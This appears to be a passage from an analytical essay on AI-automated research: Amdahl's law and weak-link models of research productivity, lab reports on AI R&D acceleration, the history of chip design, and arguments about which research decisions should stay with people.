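The length of the runs explains much of the apparent conflict between the Virtual Cell and Pando logs. The whole Pando project lasted 25.5 hours, and the Virtual Cell system set a new record during 21 hours without a message from a person, so both systems could make progress alone for about a day. Over a month, problems arise that rarely occur in a day, such as storage failures, exhausted usage allowances and a change of goal before the final test. Only about 10 of the Virtual Cell campaign's 37 launches ran to their planned end.

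Evaluation was also much faster in Pando, where a quick test took about 4 minutes and a thorough one about 35. The agent ran the same code twice on the quick test, got 83.5% and then 77.3%, and worked out for itself that the test was too noisy. In the Virtual Cell campaign, each official result used up half a day's allowance, so it mattered more that someone read it closely. An agent that can test often can learn by trial and error some of what a person would otherwise have to infer.

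Human help may also matter more when the score is unclear. The Pando agent had a single accuracy figure to raise. One component of the Virtual Cell score never changed, but the overall score didn't show this, and the materials project had no overall score. When Queen and colleagues gave their system a well-defined task, classifying variable stars, it reached 86.2% accuracy without steering, compared with 83.6% for a model built on expert-designed features. That figure averages accuracy across the types of star, so rare types count as much as common ones.

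The people also differed in expertise. The Virtual Cell team had little experience of modelling cells, which may be why the researcher's comments on results were more reliable than the technical suggestions. The scientist who steered the protein project knew the field. Wang and colleagues suggest that a newcomer can steer such a system by judgement and that an expert can refine the work later. None of these five studies put a newcomer and an expert in charge of the same project.

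## What moving judgement upward does to research productivity

In the Virtual Cell campaign, each gain took more messages and more money than the one before. Handing more decisions to the system would reduce the human time a project needs. The saving depends on how much time people spent on those decisions and how much extra checking the handover creates. A formula from computer engineering gives a first estimate of it.

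### One slow stage

Suppose a project takes time T, and stage i takes a share pᵢ of it. If AI makes that stage sᵢ times faster, it now takes pᵢT/sᵢ. Adding up the stages and dividing the old total by the new one gives

speed-up = 1 / (p₁/s₁ + p₂/s₂ + … + pₙ/sₙ)

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. He argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run on many processors at once.

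| Stage | Share of old time | Speed-up | New time, as a share of the old total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and running experiments | 50% | 20 | 2.5% |
| Analysis and writing | 30% | 5 | 6% |
| Human decisions | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| Whole project | 100% | 3.5 | 28.5% |

In this example, the speed-up can never exceed 5, because the human 20% would remain even if everything else took no time. Improving what AI already does well also helps little. Making the coding 40 times faster instead of 20 raises the overall speed-up only from 3.5 to 3.7.

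Faster work may also give people more to check. If validation doubles the time people spend on a project, from 20% of the original total to 40%, the project takes 48.5% of its original time. The speed-up falls to about 2.1 times, and the maximum possible, if the automated work took no time, falls to 2.5 times.

The same calculation shows when letting AI set up the search makes research faster. Suppose the human 20% consists of 10% for setting up the search and 10% for validating the result, and AI makes the setup ten times faster. If validation takes no longer than before, the overall speed-up rises from 3.5 to 5.1. If people need 50% more time to validate a search they didn't set up, it rises only to 4.1. If they need 90% more time, the gain from the handover disappears. So the forecast that architects will become validators implies faster research only if the extra checking takes less time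 than the handover saves. None of the processor studies measured either amount of time.

The formula assumes that the stages stay the same, that the group works on one project at a time, and that the results are as good as before. In practice the stages change, because people try more ideas when each one is quick to try. A stage that became 20 times faster per attempt can therefore still take as long as before. If the quality also changes, a speed-up of 3.5 could mean 3.5 times as many good results or 3.5 times as many mistakes.

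### Many projects at once

A group can get around part of the limit by running several projects in parallel. Suppose a researcher works 2,000 hours a year and used to finish two projects of 1,000 hours each. In the example above, a project now takes 285 hours, 200 of which need the researcher. The researcher can finish seven projects a year one at a time, or ten by starting new ones while the machine works on the others. With the doubled validation, each project needs 400 human hours, so the researcher can finish only five a year even with perfect overlap.

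Human time may not be what runs out first. If each project needs h hours of attention, c hours of computing and e laboratory slots, and the group has H, C and E of these a year, then

projects per year ≤ the smallest of H/h, C/c and E/e

Suppose each project needs one laboratory slot and the researcher can get four a year. The researcher can then complete only four projects a year, which at 200 hours each leaves 1,200 hours to spare. A fifth slot would allow another project, but hiring a colleague or buying a better coding agent would not.

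Different fields reach different limits first. Searches for processor designs are limited by simulation time. In mathematics, a computer can confirm a formal proof quickly, but people still want to understand it. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind expects "proof indigestion" as proofs arrive faster than anyone can review them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues that laboratory work is the limit for much of science, since cells need time to grow and reactions need time to finish. Automated laboratories can run more experiments, including overnight, but they suit only some fields and can't make cells grow faster.

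Once research is limited by the capacity to run experiments, more ideas mostly lengthen the queue of ideas waiting to be tested. Stanford HAI (2026) makes the related point in its AI Index that scientists are unlikely to pay to test an AI-generated hypothesis without good reason to expect a finding.

### Weak links and better choices

Amdahl's law describes work that people do in a fixed recipe. Economists have a more general formula for production in which one poor input can spoil the rest. The economist Charles Jones used such a weak-link model in 2011 to help explain why some countries stay poor: a factory with good machines and trained workers still produces little if the electricity keeps failing. In one common version,

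output = (p₁x₁ʳ + p₂x₂ʳ + … + pₙxₙʳ)^(1/r)

Here xᵢ is the amount of work of type i compared with before, and pᵢ is its weight. The number r describes how well extra work of one type makes up for a shortage of another. The table uses the weights from the project above, with 20 times as much coding and experimentation, five times as much analysis and the same amount of human decision-making.

| r | How the kinds of work combine | Output compared with before |
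|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each fully replaces the others | 11.7 |
| Close to 0 | Each partly replaces the others | 7.2 |
| −1 | Same result as Amdahl's law | 3.5 |
| −2 | Shortages hurt more | 2.2 |
| Very negative | Only the scarcest kind counts | 1.0 |

The same improvements in AI therefore either multiply output by nearly 12 or leave it unchanged, depending on r, which is hard to measure and probably differs between fields. A group short of laboratory time can sometimes run simulations instead, which makes r larger, but a company that needs a clinical trial can't replace it with more code.

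The scarce kind of work can also improve in quality without getting faster. If a laboratory runs 100 experiments a year and 5 of them lead to a discovery, it can double its discoveries by choosing better experiments, so that 10 succeed, even if each one takes as long as before.

*Conjecture Machines* describes a small case from a search for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two candidates, and Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's agent for generating hypotheses, picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of the agent's three blocked the scarring. This is weak evidence that the agent chooses better. If two of the five drugs worked and the five were split at random, two to Peltz and three to the agent, the agent would get both working drugs 30% of the time. Google DeepMind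 also chose this example, which weakens the evidence further. But if the agent does choose better, that is useful because researchers get more out of each test.

The benefit of choosing which idea to pursue depends on how well someone can predict results. Suppose the value of ideas follows a bell curve, and predictions have a correlation of ρ with the true values. Picking the most promising of n ideas then beats a random pick by ρ × m(n) standard deviations on average, where m(n) is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

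| Correlation between prediction and value | Best of 10 ideas | Best of 100 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

Under these assumptions, doubling the correlation improves results more than having ten times as many ideas. In ArchEval, the performance models GPT-5.5 built itself achieved a correlation of about 0.2, and Jaffe and Sherburn found that AI models' predictions of experimental results are improving only slowly. A laboratory that had unlimited hypotheses but couldn't rank them would do no better than one that tested whatever came up next.

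### Four meanings of "more productive"

People use "productivity" for at least four quantities: output per researcher, cost per result, the speed of a field, and the value of its results. They can move in opposite directions. For example, in an invented field, 20 researchers each cost $200,000 a year, and adopting AI adds $150,000 a year for each of them.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Results per researcher per year | 2 | 5 |
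| Cost per result | $100,000 | $70,000 |
| Distinct results in the field per year | 40 | 60 |
| Average value of a distinct result | 1 | 0.6 |
| Total value per year | 40 | 36 |

Each researcher produces 2.5 times as much, and each result costs 30% less. But 40 of the 100 results repeat what another group has already found, so the field produces 60 distinct results a year, only 20 more than before. If researchers have also moved to safer questions, the total value can fall by a tenth.

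These numbers are made up, but models' research ideas do lack variety, so repeated results are a real risk. On the other hand, the comparison doesn't account for how a single result can be worth more than everything else in the table. A new method that every other group adopts speeds up the whole field, even though it counts as one result for one researcher.

### Hours saved and hypotheses waiting

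The broadest evidence on working scientists comes from *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. It combined records of AI use with a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble (2026) discussed the results with Mihai Codreanu, the Google economist who co-led the study.

The researchers reported saving about seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that means doing the same work in 33 hours, a speed-up of 1.2 times. Nearly half of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking AI output. Someone who spends exactly a quarter keeps a little over five hours, which reduces the speed-up to 1.15 times. This is useful but far below the gains reported for design loops on single tasks, as one would expect from Amdahl's law.

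Self-reported hours are weak evidence, though. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for relying on a staff survey. Its objections covered the sample size, the framing of the questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. METR had met that last problem in its own early-2025 trial, where experienced software developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. People are probably no better at estimating their own speed now, even though AI tools have improved enormously since then.

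The survey's other results fit the idea of a moving bottleneck. Of the researchers, 44% said their main bottleneck had moved downstream in the past two years, and 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The backlog doesn't by itself show that science is losing good ideas, because the study did not look at the quality of the hypotheses, as Codreanu told Gamble. He suspects that most are plausible enough to be worth considering, but if he is wrong, little is lost by leaving them untested.

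Laboratories do not explain everything either. Nearly a quarter of respondents named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, as did about a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering. Building more laboratories would help these respondents but do little for the majority, even in those fields, whose constraint was something else.

About half of the researchers said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, although most also reported broader research agendas and greater ambition. These findings are compatible because AI can make it easier to borrow a method from another discipline and also make an incremental project so quick that it's hard to turn down. Hours saved would rise in either case, so they can't show which effect is larger.

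Codreanu is optimistic that AI can help rank the backlog by feasibility, novelty and expected value. Someone would still have to decide how to weight them. If the ranking favours feasibility, it could push the laboratory further towards safe projects while its success rate rises.

### What the AI laboratories report

A large effect should be easiest to find at AI companies, because their researchers have the best models, much of their work is code, and they can test many ideas entirely on a computer. Even so, the reports from the autumn of 2026 seem to disagree.

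In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. Google's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed the model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

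In late November, by contrast, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also linked it to the faster release schedule but did not claim that the process runs on its own. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

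The two accounts may be compatible. Four releases in five weeks show how quickly Google can turn out products, but not how quickly its best model is improving. AI could also be helping a lot while progress stays at the old pace, if the remaining problems are getting harder and progress would otherwise have slowed. Or something may have changed in the weeks between the report and the interview. Without figures from Kavukcuoglu, we can't tell which of these explanations is right, but the October report has the more specific evidence.

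Productivity depends on how many hours people spend on code changes, but the 88% figure measures only the share of changes they touch. Suppose every change used to take the same human effort. If 12% of changes now need no human effort and the rest take as much as before, coding is only 1.14 times faster. If each of the remaining changes takes a tenth of the old effort, coding is more than 11 times faster.

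The reported effect at Anthropic is much larger. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports company figures that Claude writes 80% of the company's code and that code output per person has risen eightfold. More code doesn't necessarily mean more research, because some of it may be longer than necessary or do things people wouldn't have bothered with before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined progress more directly, using internal data and interviews.

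*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's work on AI research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. It also reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further.

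An eightfold rise in code is consistent with a doubling of progress under Amdahl's law. If coding had been 57% of the work and became eight times faster, with no change in the rest, the whole would go twice as fast. This is only an illustration, since progress in AI also depends on computing power, and producing eight times as much code isn't the same as coding eight times faster. But it does show that progress can double despite a large bottleneck.

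Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the public models alone are consistent with one sudden jump and no change in the underlying rate, and that the case for acceleration is stronger when unreleased models are included. Still, METR had far better access than anyone else outside the company, and its finding is the best available evidence against the view that human judgement already keeps AI research at its old pace.

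METR's report on public models two weeks later helps explain which stages are speeding up. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured task length by the time a skilled person would need. They found that the length of task a model can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, that length reached up to 27 hours. The models usually matched or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks.

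The time such a model saves depends on how much human checking its work needs. Suppose the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 27 hours, and checking each attempt takes a person three hours. If the person does the failed tasks by hand, each task takes an average of 3 + 13.5 = 16.5 hours of human time, a speed-up of 1.6. If the model can instead retry with a fresh 50% chance each time, it needs two attempts on average, so checking takes six hours and the speed-up is 4.5. With an automatic check, almost no human time is needed. Real models gain less from retries because they tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks.

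The models were weaker on work nearer the top of the design stack. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so this gap may close. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and cautions that it may not extend to other work.

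Designing an evaluation is the same kind of task as building the evaluator for a design loop. If models get much faster at everything else but stay poor at this, that work will take up a growing share of a project's time, even at a company where overall progress has doubled.

### When chip designers stopped drawing gates

Chip designers have been through a similar change. Until the 1980s, they commonly drew circuits gate by gate, where a gate is a tiny circuit that performs one logical operation, such as AND or OR. From the late 1980s, logic synthesis programs took over much of that work. The designer described what the chip should do on each clock tick, using a language such as Verilog, and set limits on speed and area. The program then chose and connected the gates.

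This moved people's decisions up by one level, much as AI is forecast to do. Designers stopped choosing between arrangements of gates and spent the time on the chip's behaviour and its limits. Output per designer rose a great deal, but companies used much of the gain to build bigger chips. In the 1990s, the American industry consortium SEMATECH estimated that the number of transistors on a chip was growing by 58% a year and the number a designer could handle by 21%. At those rates, after ten years a chip would have about 97 times as many transistors and a designer could handle about 7 times as many, so a project would need a team about 14 times as large. Chip companies complained of a productivity gap even though output per designer was growing quickly.

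Verification became a large part of the work. Around 2000, engineers often used the rule of thumb that it took 70% of the effort in a design project. In the Wilson Research Group's industry surveys in the 2010s, the figure was nearer 55% of project time. Making all the other work instantaneous would speed up a project by at most 1.8 times if verification takes 55% of the time, and 1.4 times if it takes 70%.

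Logic synthesis was only one reason verification kept taking a large share of engineers' time. A larger chip has far more possible states to test, and designers would have faced that problem with any method that let them build larger chips. Faster simulators and programs that generate tests automatically made engineers more productive at verification, but its share stayed high because the work grew too. Research could follow the same pattern if cheaper experiments lead people to attempt harder questions. Checking could then take a rising share of researchers' time even as they discovered much more.

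Chip designers have a way to check automated work that people who delegate decisions to AI mostly lack. A program can compare the gates with the designer's description and prove that the two behave identically, so nobody has to read the gates. An architect who lets a language model write the scoring function has no complete description of the company's goals to check it against, and writing one would take much of the work the model was supposed to save.

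## Arguments about which decisions should stay with people

A model might one day learn a company's goals well enough to write good scoring functions without being given a complete description of those goals. People would still have to decide whether to let it write them. Some arguments about that decision depend on what AI can do now, so they will change as AI improves. Others concern people's ability to check results or their right to choose goals, and better AI doesn't settle those.

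| Argument | Conclusion | What it is about | Effect of better AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated discovery | Machines should invent and test the designs | What AI can do now | Strengthens it |
| Regress | The highest standard comes from outside the system | What people should decide | None |
| Delegation test, first part | People must stay able to explain and contest results | What people can check | Weakens one of its two reasons |
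| Delegation test, second part | Accountable people judge which questions matter and what findings mean | What people should decide | None |
| Skill loss | People who skip the lower work may never learn to judge it | What people can check | Fewer errors to catch, but less practice at catching them |

### More designs and better designs

Sankaralingam (2026), in *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment*, makes the boldest case for handing discovery to machines. AlphaZero is a program that taught itself chess and surpassed all earlier chess engines. The argument has five steps:

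1. Smaller transistors no longer bring large automatic gains, so chips have to improve through better architecture.
2. The number of possible architectures is practically infinite.
3. A human team tries perhaps 50 to 100 structurally different designs per product generation.
4. Inventing an architecture is a reasoning task, and language models are good at reasoning.
5. Automated systems that try thousands of designs a week will therefore find better ones.

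In April 2026 Sankaralingam predicted that purely human-driven architecture research would be obsolete within two years.

The fifth step doesn't follow from the size of the design space. Sankaralingam's example is a simplified processor with 20 yes-or-no choices and 30 settings with ten possible values each, which allows 2²⁰ × 10³⁰, or about 10³⁶, designs (the paper gives 10³⁹). The proposed "idea factory" would consider 10,000 candidates a week, or about half a million a year. That is a negligible share of 10³⁶, as is 100. To outperform people, the factory would have to propose better candidates or be better at picking out the good ones.

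Extra candidates help, but less than you might expect from their number. Suppose again that the value of designs follows a bell curve, and that the factory picks the design with the best predicted value. The table shows how much better that pick is than a random one, in standard deviations.

| Correlation between prediction and value | Best of 100 designs | Best of 10,000 designs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
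| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| 1 (perfect prediction) | 2.51 | 3.85 |

Generating a hundred times as many designs increases the chosen design's advantage over the average one by about half, while doubling the correlation doubles that advantage. At a correlation of 0.2, the benefit of the extra designs disappears if the machine's average design is 0.27 standard deviations worse than a person's. The benefit also shrinks if many of the 10,000 designs are variations on the same idea. But if a few designs are far better than a bell curve would predict, as Sankaralingam seems to believe, a wide search is worth more than the table suggests.

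The factory's own filters rely heavily on prediction. Language models would discard 9,500 of the 10,000 candidates by reasoning about them, before any program estimated their performance, and only about five would reach an established simulator. An excellent but unusual design could be discarded before it got there.

Sankaralingam's main experiment tests the fourth step, that models can do the reasoning. One model extracted problems from the opening pages of 95 recent papers, leaving out the solutions, and another proposed five solutions to each. A third compared the proposals with the published papers and judged that 232 of the 475 matched the published idea and another 239 were good alternatives. Sankaralingam gives different totals elsewhere in the paper for what seems to be the same experiment. The experiment did not measure whether the proposed hardware would be fast. In the introduction,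 Sankaralingam promises automated designs two to three times better than human ones, but the experimental section contains no such comparison.

The experiment shows that models can produce plausible mechanisms for a well-stated problem, which is impressive but falls short of the fifth step. The prefetcher contest comes closer to testing that step. Gonzalez and colleagues' system went through more than 12,000 candidates in its first stage alone, and its final design beat the best human entry by 0.3%.

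Sankaralingam also argues from opportunities that human architects missed. A language model does a lot of calculation when it processes a prompt, but it mostly waits for data from memory when it generates the reply. Using different hardware for the two phases could raise throughput by 1.8 to 2.5 times, but chip companies kept selling one design for both. Sankaralingam blames this on academics who lacked data about real use and companies that wanted to sell a single product. Those are problems of incentives and of choosing the question, and a system that proposes more pairs of designs doesn't help a company that won't sell two products.

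The proposal leaves people to define objectives, specify constraints, formulate problems and oversee major decisions, such as whether to manufacture a chip. This division may not last, because the factory would also find new problems by studying data from chips in use, working out what would limit performance once the current problem is solved, and checking whether that problem needs solving at all. The paper doesn't test whether problems found this way are worth solving.

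Sankaralingam accepts that a search with an inaccurate evaluator will optimise the wrong thing, and relies on data from deployed chips to correct the evaluator. Such data can show that a chip runs today's software slowly, but they are much less informative about customers who bought a different chip, or about how much speed a company should give up for security.

### Where the highest standard comes from

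Sankaralingam's factory gets its idea of a better chip from people, at least at the start. According to the regress argument, no system can avoid some dependence of this kind:

1. A search needs a standard that separates better candidates from worse ones.
2. If an outer loop chooses that standard, it needs a second standard for comparing standards.
3. If another loop chooses the second standard, it needs a third, and so on.
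4. A real system has a finite number of loops.
5. The highest standard therefore comes from outside the system.

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) describes a program that uses a language model to improve other programs, including itself. Comparing versions of this program requires a measure of how well each one improves programs. The paper notes that skill at improving improvers is hard to define without circularity, so STOP scores each version by its average result on a set of ordinary tasks, not by how well it improves other improvers.

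*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) describes a system in which one model writes reward functions and other models train on them. The first model earns a reward when the others do well on a fixed set of validation problems. Performance on separate test problems also rose, so the system was learning to write better rewards for those tasks, though it did not choose the tasks.

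The argument's last step, that people should provide the standard for research, needs a further premise, such as that research ought to serve people. The first four steps show only that the system didn't choose its highest standard by applying a higher one. That standard could be random or left over from training, and it need not come from a person. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that engineers provide the rewards in AI, while biologists ultimately trace animals' motivation to evolution.

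Some regresses end on their own. Lipman's economics paper *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) considers someone who must choose an action, a method for choosing the action, a method for choosing that method, and so on. It proves that the sequence reaches a fixed point, where the options already include every available way of thinking further about them. Trammell's *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty* (2021) proves that uncertainty about which decision theory to use can also settle under certain conditions. An AI system might similarly settle on its own search methods. But Lipman's decision-maker has preferences from the start, so the proof doesn't show how a system could get goals from nothing.

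In *A Regress Argument Concerning Autonomous Self-Correction in AI Agents*, Lee-Sursin and Ryoo (2026) apply the same reasoning to errors. An agent that corrects its own work has to assess it, the assessment can be wrong, and so can the assessment of the assessment. They consider several ways to stop the regress, including feedback from the environment and tolerating imperfect correction, and conclude that each has a drawback. This version of the argument is about what anyone can check. For a cache policy the drawback may be small, since a check that catches most errors is still useful.

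Even if people have to set the highest standard, doing so may take them very little work. A user of SAGA, Du and colleagues' goal-revising system, can start with one sentence asking for antibiotics that are "highly potent, safe, and synthesizable". People can also teach a system what they want without writing it down. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared short video clips of an agent's behaviour, and the agent learned its objective from their choices. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reports that this can require feedback on as little as 1% of the agent's actions.

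Suppose a vague goal is compatible with 1,000 scoring formulas. If each comparison rules out half of the remaining formulas, ten comparisons are enough to find the right one. A person could do that in a few minutes, provided the right formula is among the 1,000 and they can tell which of two results is better.

A system can also learn from judgements people have already made. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains one model to predict which of two papers the research community values more, using signals such as citations, and a second model to propose ideas that the first rates highly. The standard still comes from people, but nobody has to make new judgements to provide it. It also reflects the community's habits, including any tendency to cite fashionable work.

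The regress argument therefore bears on where goals come from, but hardly at all on how much human work remains. A short goal still leaves important decisions open. If people ask for a "safe" drug, for example, the system has to decide how much toxicity is acceptable in one that would save someone's life. The system would then make most of the trade-offs, even though people had provided the goal.

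People also disagree about goals and need a method for settling the disagreement. Robinson (2025), in *The AI-design regress*, shows that they can disagree about the method too, so choosing one raises the same problem again. Robinson finds existing rules for where to stop this regress either too arbitrary or too hard to implement, and proposes a new one.

### A test that assumes AI is better

If people need to provide only one sentence, they may wonder why they should do more. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, offer a reason that doesn't rely on AI's weaknesses. They assume that AI beats human researchers at the main work of science, with fewer errors, less bias and less wasted effort. They then propose a test with two parts:

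- **Human understanding.** Researchers may delegate a task only if scientists as a community can still make sense of the results, argue for them and challenge them on their own, and won't lose the skills this takes.
- **Human direction.** Accountable people judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

No single person has to understand everything, because a community can divide the knowledge among its members.

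Heidari and Mohseni defend the first part of the test by arguing that understanding is valuable in itself and that it lets people notice and correct failures. They defend the second part by arguing that a society can't govern what it can't question. Of these three arguments, only the one about correcting failures depends on how far people can trust AI. It would be weaker if someone could independently confirm that the systems are reliable and pursue the right aims, but the other two would still apply.

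They defend the second part of the test even for an AI that knows human values perfectly. They compare this case to an election, where someone who could predict the winner with certainty still couldn't replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from citizens deliberating and voting.

The comparison works best for decisions that people already make together. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that scientists and funders choose most research questions with little input from the people affected. Their argument therefore supports opening up that choice at least as strongly as it supports leaving it with the researchers who make it now. It also matters little for routine decisions, which they would let people delegate as long as people keep control of the standards and the authority to reject a proposal. By that rule, a model could draft the scoring function for a cache if a named architect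 adopted it for reasons they could state.

Heidari and Mohseni worked in much this way. Heidari wrote the thesis, the recommendations and the first draft without AI. She discloses that she adopted Claude's suggested wording for the two-part test with minor changes, and that Claude identified four of the main objections. The test evidently allows a machine to contribute a great deal to a decision that a person endorses.

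Heidari and Mohseni nearly reverse the forecast in *Agentic Architect*, which leaves people as validators. They allow the most delegation in validation and keep the choice of questions and the interpretation of results with people. But they add that if AI also did the original work, a successful check verifies the result without making it understood, which requires that people can explain and contest it.

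One of the differing views collected in *How should the advent of large language models affect the practice of science?* (2023) is stricter. It holds that human scientists should keep making the key decisions however intelligent AI becomes, because treating AI systems as accountable persons would have undesirable consequences far beyond science. By contrast, *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that whoever created an AI scientist will at first take responsibility, and credit, for its results. A company could then be responsible for a project whose research question it did not choose.

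Other researchers think AI systems can provide the necessary reasons themselves. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues that groups of different models would expose one another's assumptions and produce the kind of explanation science needs. That could make results much easier for people to understand. But if the explanation made sense only to the models, the result would still fail the first part of Heidari and Mohseni's test.

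The most serious objection to keeping decisions with people is the harm from slower discoveries. Suppose a disease kills 50,000 people a year and AI working alone would find a cure two years sooner than a human-led project. Insisting on the human-led project could then lead to up to 100,000 more deaths.

Heidari and Mohseni reply that people can use a treatment before they understand it. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works. An AI-found drug that passes clinical trials can go into use at once, labelled as not yet understood. In exceptional cases, they would also allow researchers to skip understanding during the research itself, provided that those affected or their representatives approve this democratically, researchers disclose it, and explaining the results gets priority later. They concede that money spent explaining a known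 result can't go towards finding a new one.

The reply deals well with the use of discoveries but less well with the pace of discovery. The exception applies only when the stakes are exceptional, so many small delays to ordinary research could add up to a great loss even if none of them qualified. How serious this is depends on how much the test slows research, which Heidari and Mohseni don't estimate. A 5% delay might be easy to accept, but doubling the length of a project would be much harder to defend.

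### Whether judgement needs the lower work

The first part of the test requires the community to keep its skills, and AI may make that difficult. Bainbridge warned that plant operators' skills fade, and that later generations who had never run a plant by hand might not have those skills at all. The skill-loss argument applies the second warning to research. Its premises are that people learn to judge research partly by doing the work lower in the stack, that AI takes that work away, and that nothing else replaces the practice.

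*Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026) gives an example from social science. To measure a policy's effect, researchers often compare how outcomes changed in places that adopted it and in places that didn't. This works only if outcomes in both groups would have moved in parallel without the policy. Unlike a student who only knows how to run the software, one who has worked through a difficult case by hand can see when AI-written code misapplies the test of that assumption.

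*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) describes a possible feedback loop. Agents reduce the need for hands-on training, so new researchers supervise agents less well. Research quality then falls, and the field relies even more on agents to compensate. In 虎嗅网's *AI让科研变成“科学自动机”，副作用是什么？* (2026), an essay on the side effects of automating science, Zheng Zhang of the University of Hong Kong recounts that a colleague's doctoral student had used an elegant mathematical method that brought no improvement. When the colleague asked why, the student didn't know, because an AI had suggested the method.

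Experiments on learners support part of the argument. Heidari and Mohseni cite a study by Shen and Tamkin in which people learned a new programming library. Those who had AI assistance did worse afterwards on conceptual understanding and debugging, and didn't save significant time. AI can also help people learn when it acts as a tutor that makes students do the work, rather than an assistant that does it for them. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Kestin and co-authors in which AI tutoring outperformed active learning in class.

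AI may also affect whether people exercise judgement at all. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants suspended judgement 35% of the time without AI, but only 1% of the time when AI advice appeared automatically. Rewarding accuracy helped, but not nearly enough to close the gap. The experimenters had chosen questions on which the advice was almost always wrong, so the effect might be smaller, or less harmful, with a reliable system.

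*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, doctors who look for growths in the bowel that can become cancer. They found such growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced AI. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients could explain some of the drop. It also didn't examine whether trainees acquire the skill.

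None of these studies tests whether doing lower-level work improves higher-level judgement. Shen and Tamkin show that people who had help with code understood the code less well, but they don't show that those people would later choose worse research questions. A direct test in processor design would have half a class write cache policies by hand for a term while the other half ran design loops. Both groups would then look for a hidden flaw in an evaluator, such as the simulator that dropped writes.

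The usual reply is that earlier tools also took over lower-level work, and people coped. Chip designers stopped drawing gates, and few researchers now do statistical calculations by hand. Heidari and Mohseni answer that specialists and toolmakers kept the understanding that other people lost. The earlier tools also automated particular steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can check the results too.

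The answer is convincing where nobody has an independent check. Designers could safely forget how to arrange gates because a program checks the arrangement, but nothing comparable checks a scoring function, so forgetting how caches behave is riskier. Zhang makes a related point about editors who judge articles well although they no longer write. They rely on skills they built as reporters, which the next generation of editors may lack.

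If the argument is right, it is mainly a reason to protect training, and it doesn't require experienced researchers to do routine work indefinitely. Heidari and Mohseni propose that new researchers do the skill-building parts of each task without AI until they can perform and assess those parts independently. Oral examinations would test whether they can.

*Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026), a study of PhD researchers, found that they mostly distinguish between tasks they are willing to delegate and tasks closer to scientific judgement. But the tasks they delegate may also be part of their training, since doctoral work teaches people to do research as well as producing results.

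Supervisors now have less reason to provide that training. One respondent to a survey of software engineering researchers, *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering Research Landscape* (2026), expected researchers to need less help from students because teaching students to do and inspect the work would take much longer than doing it with AI.
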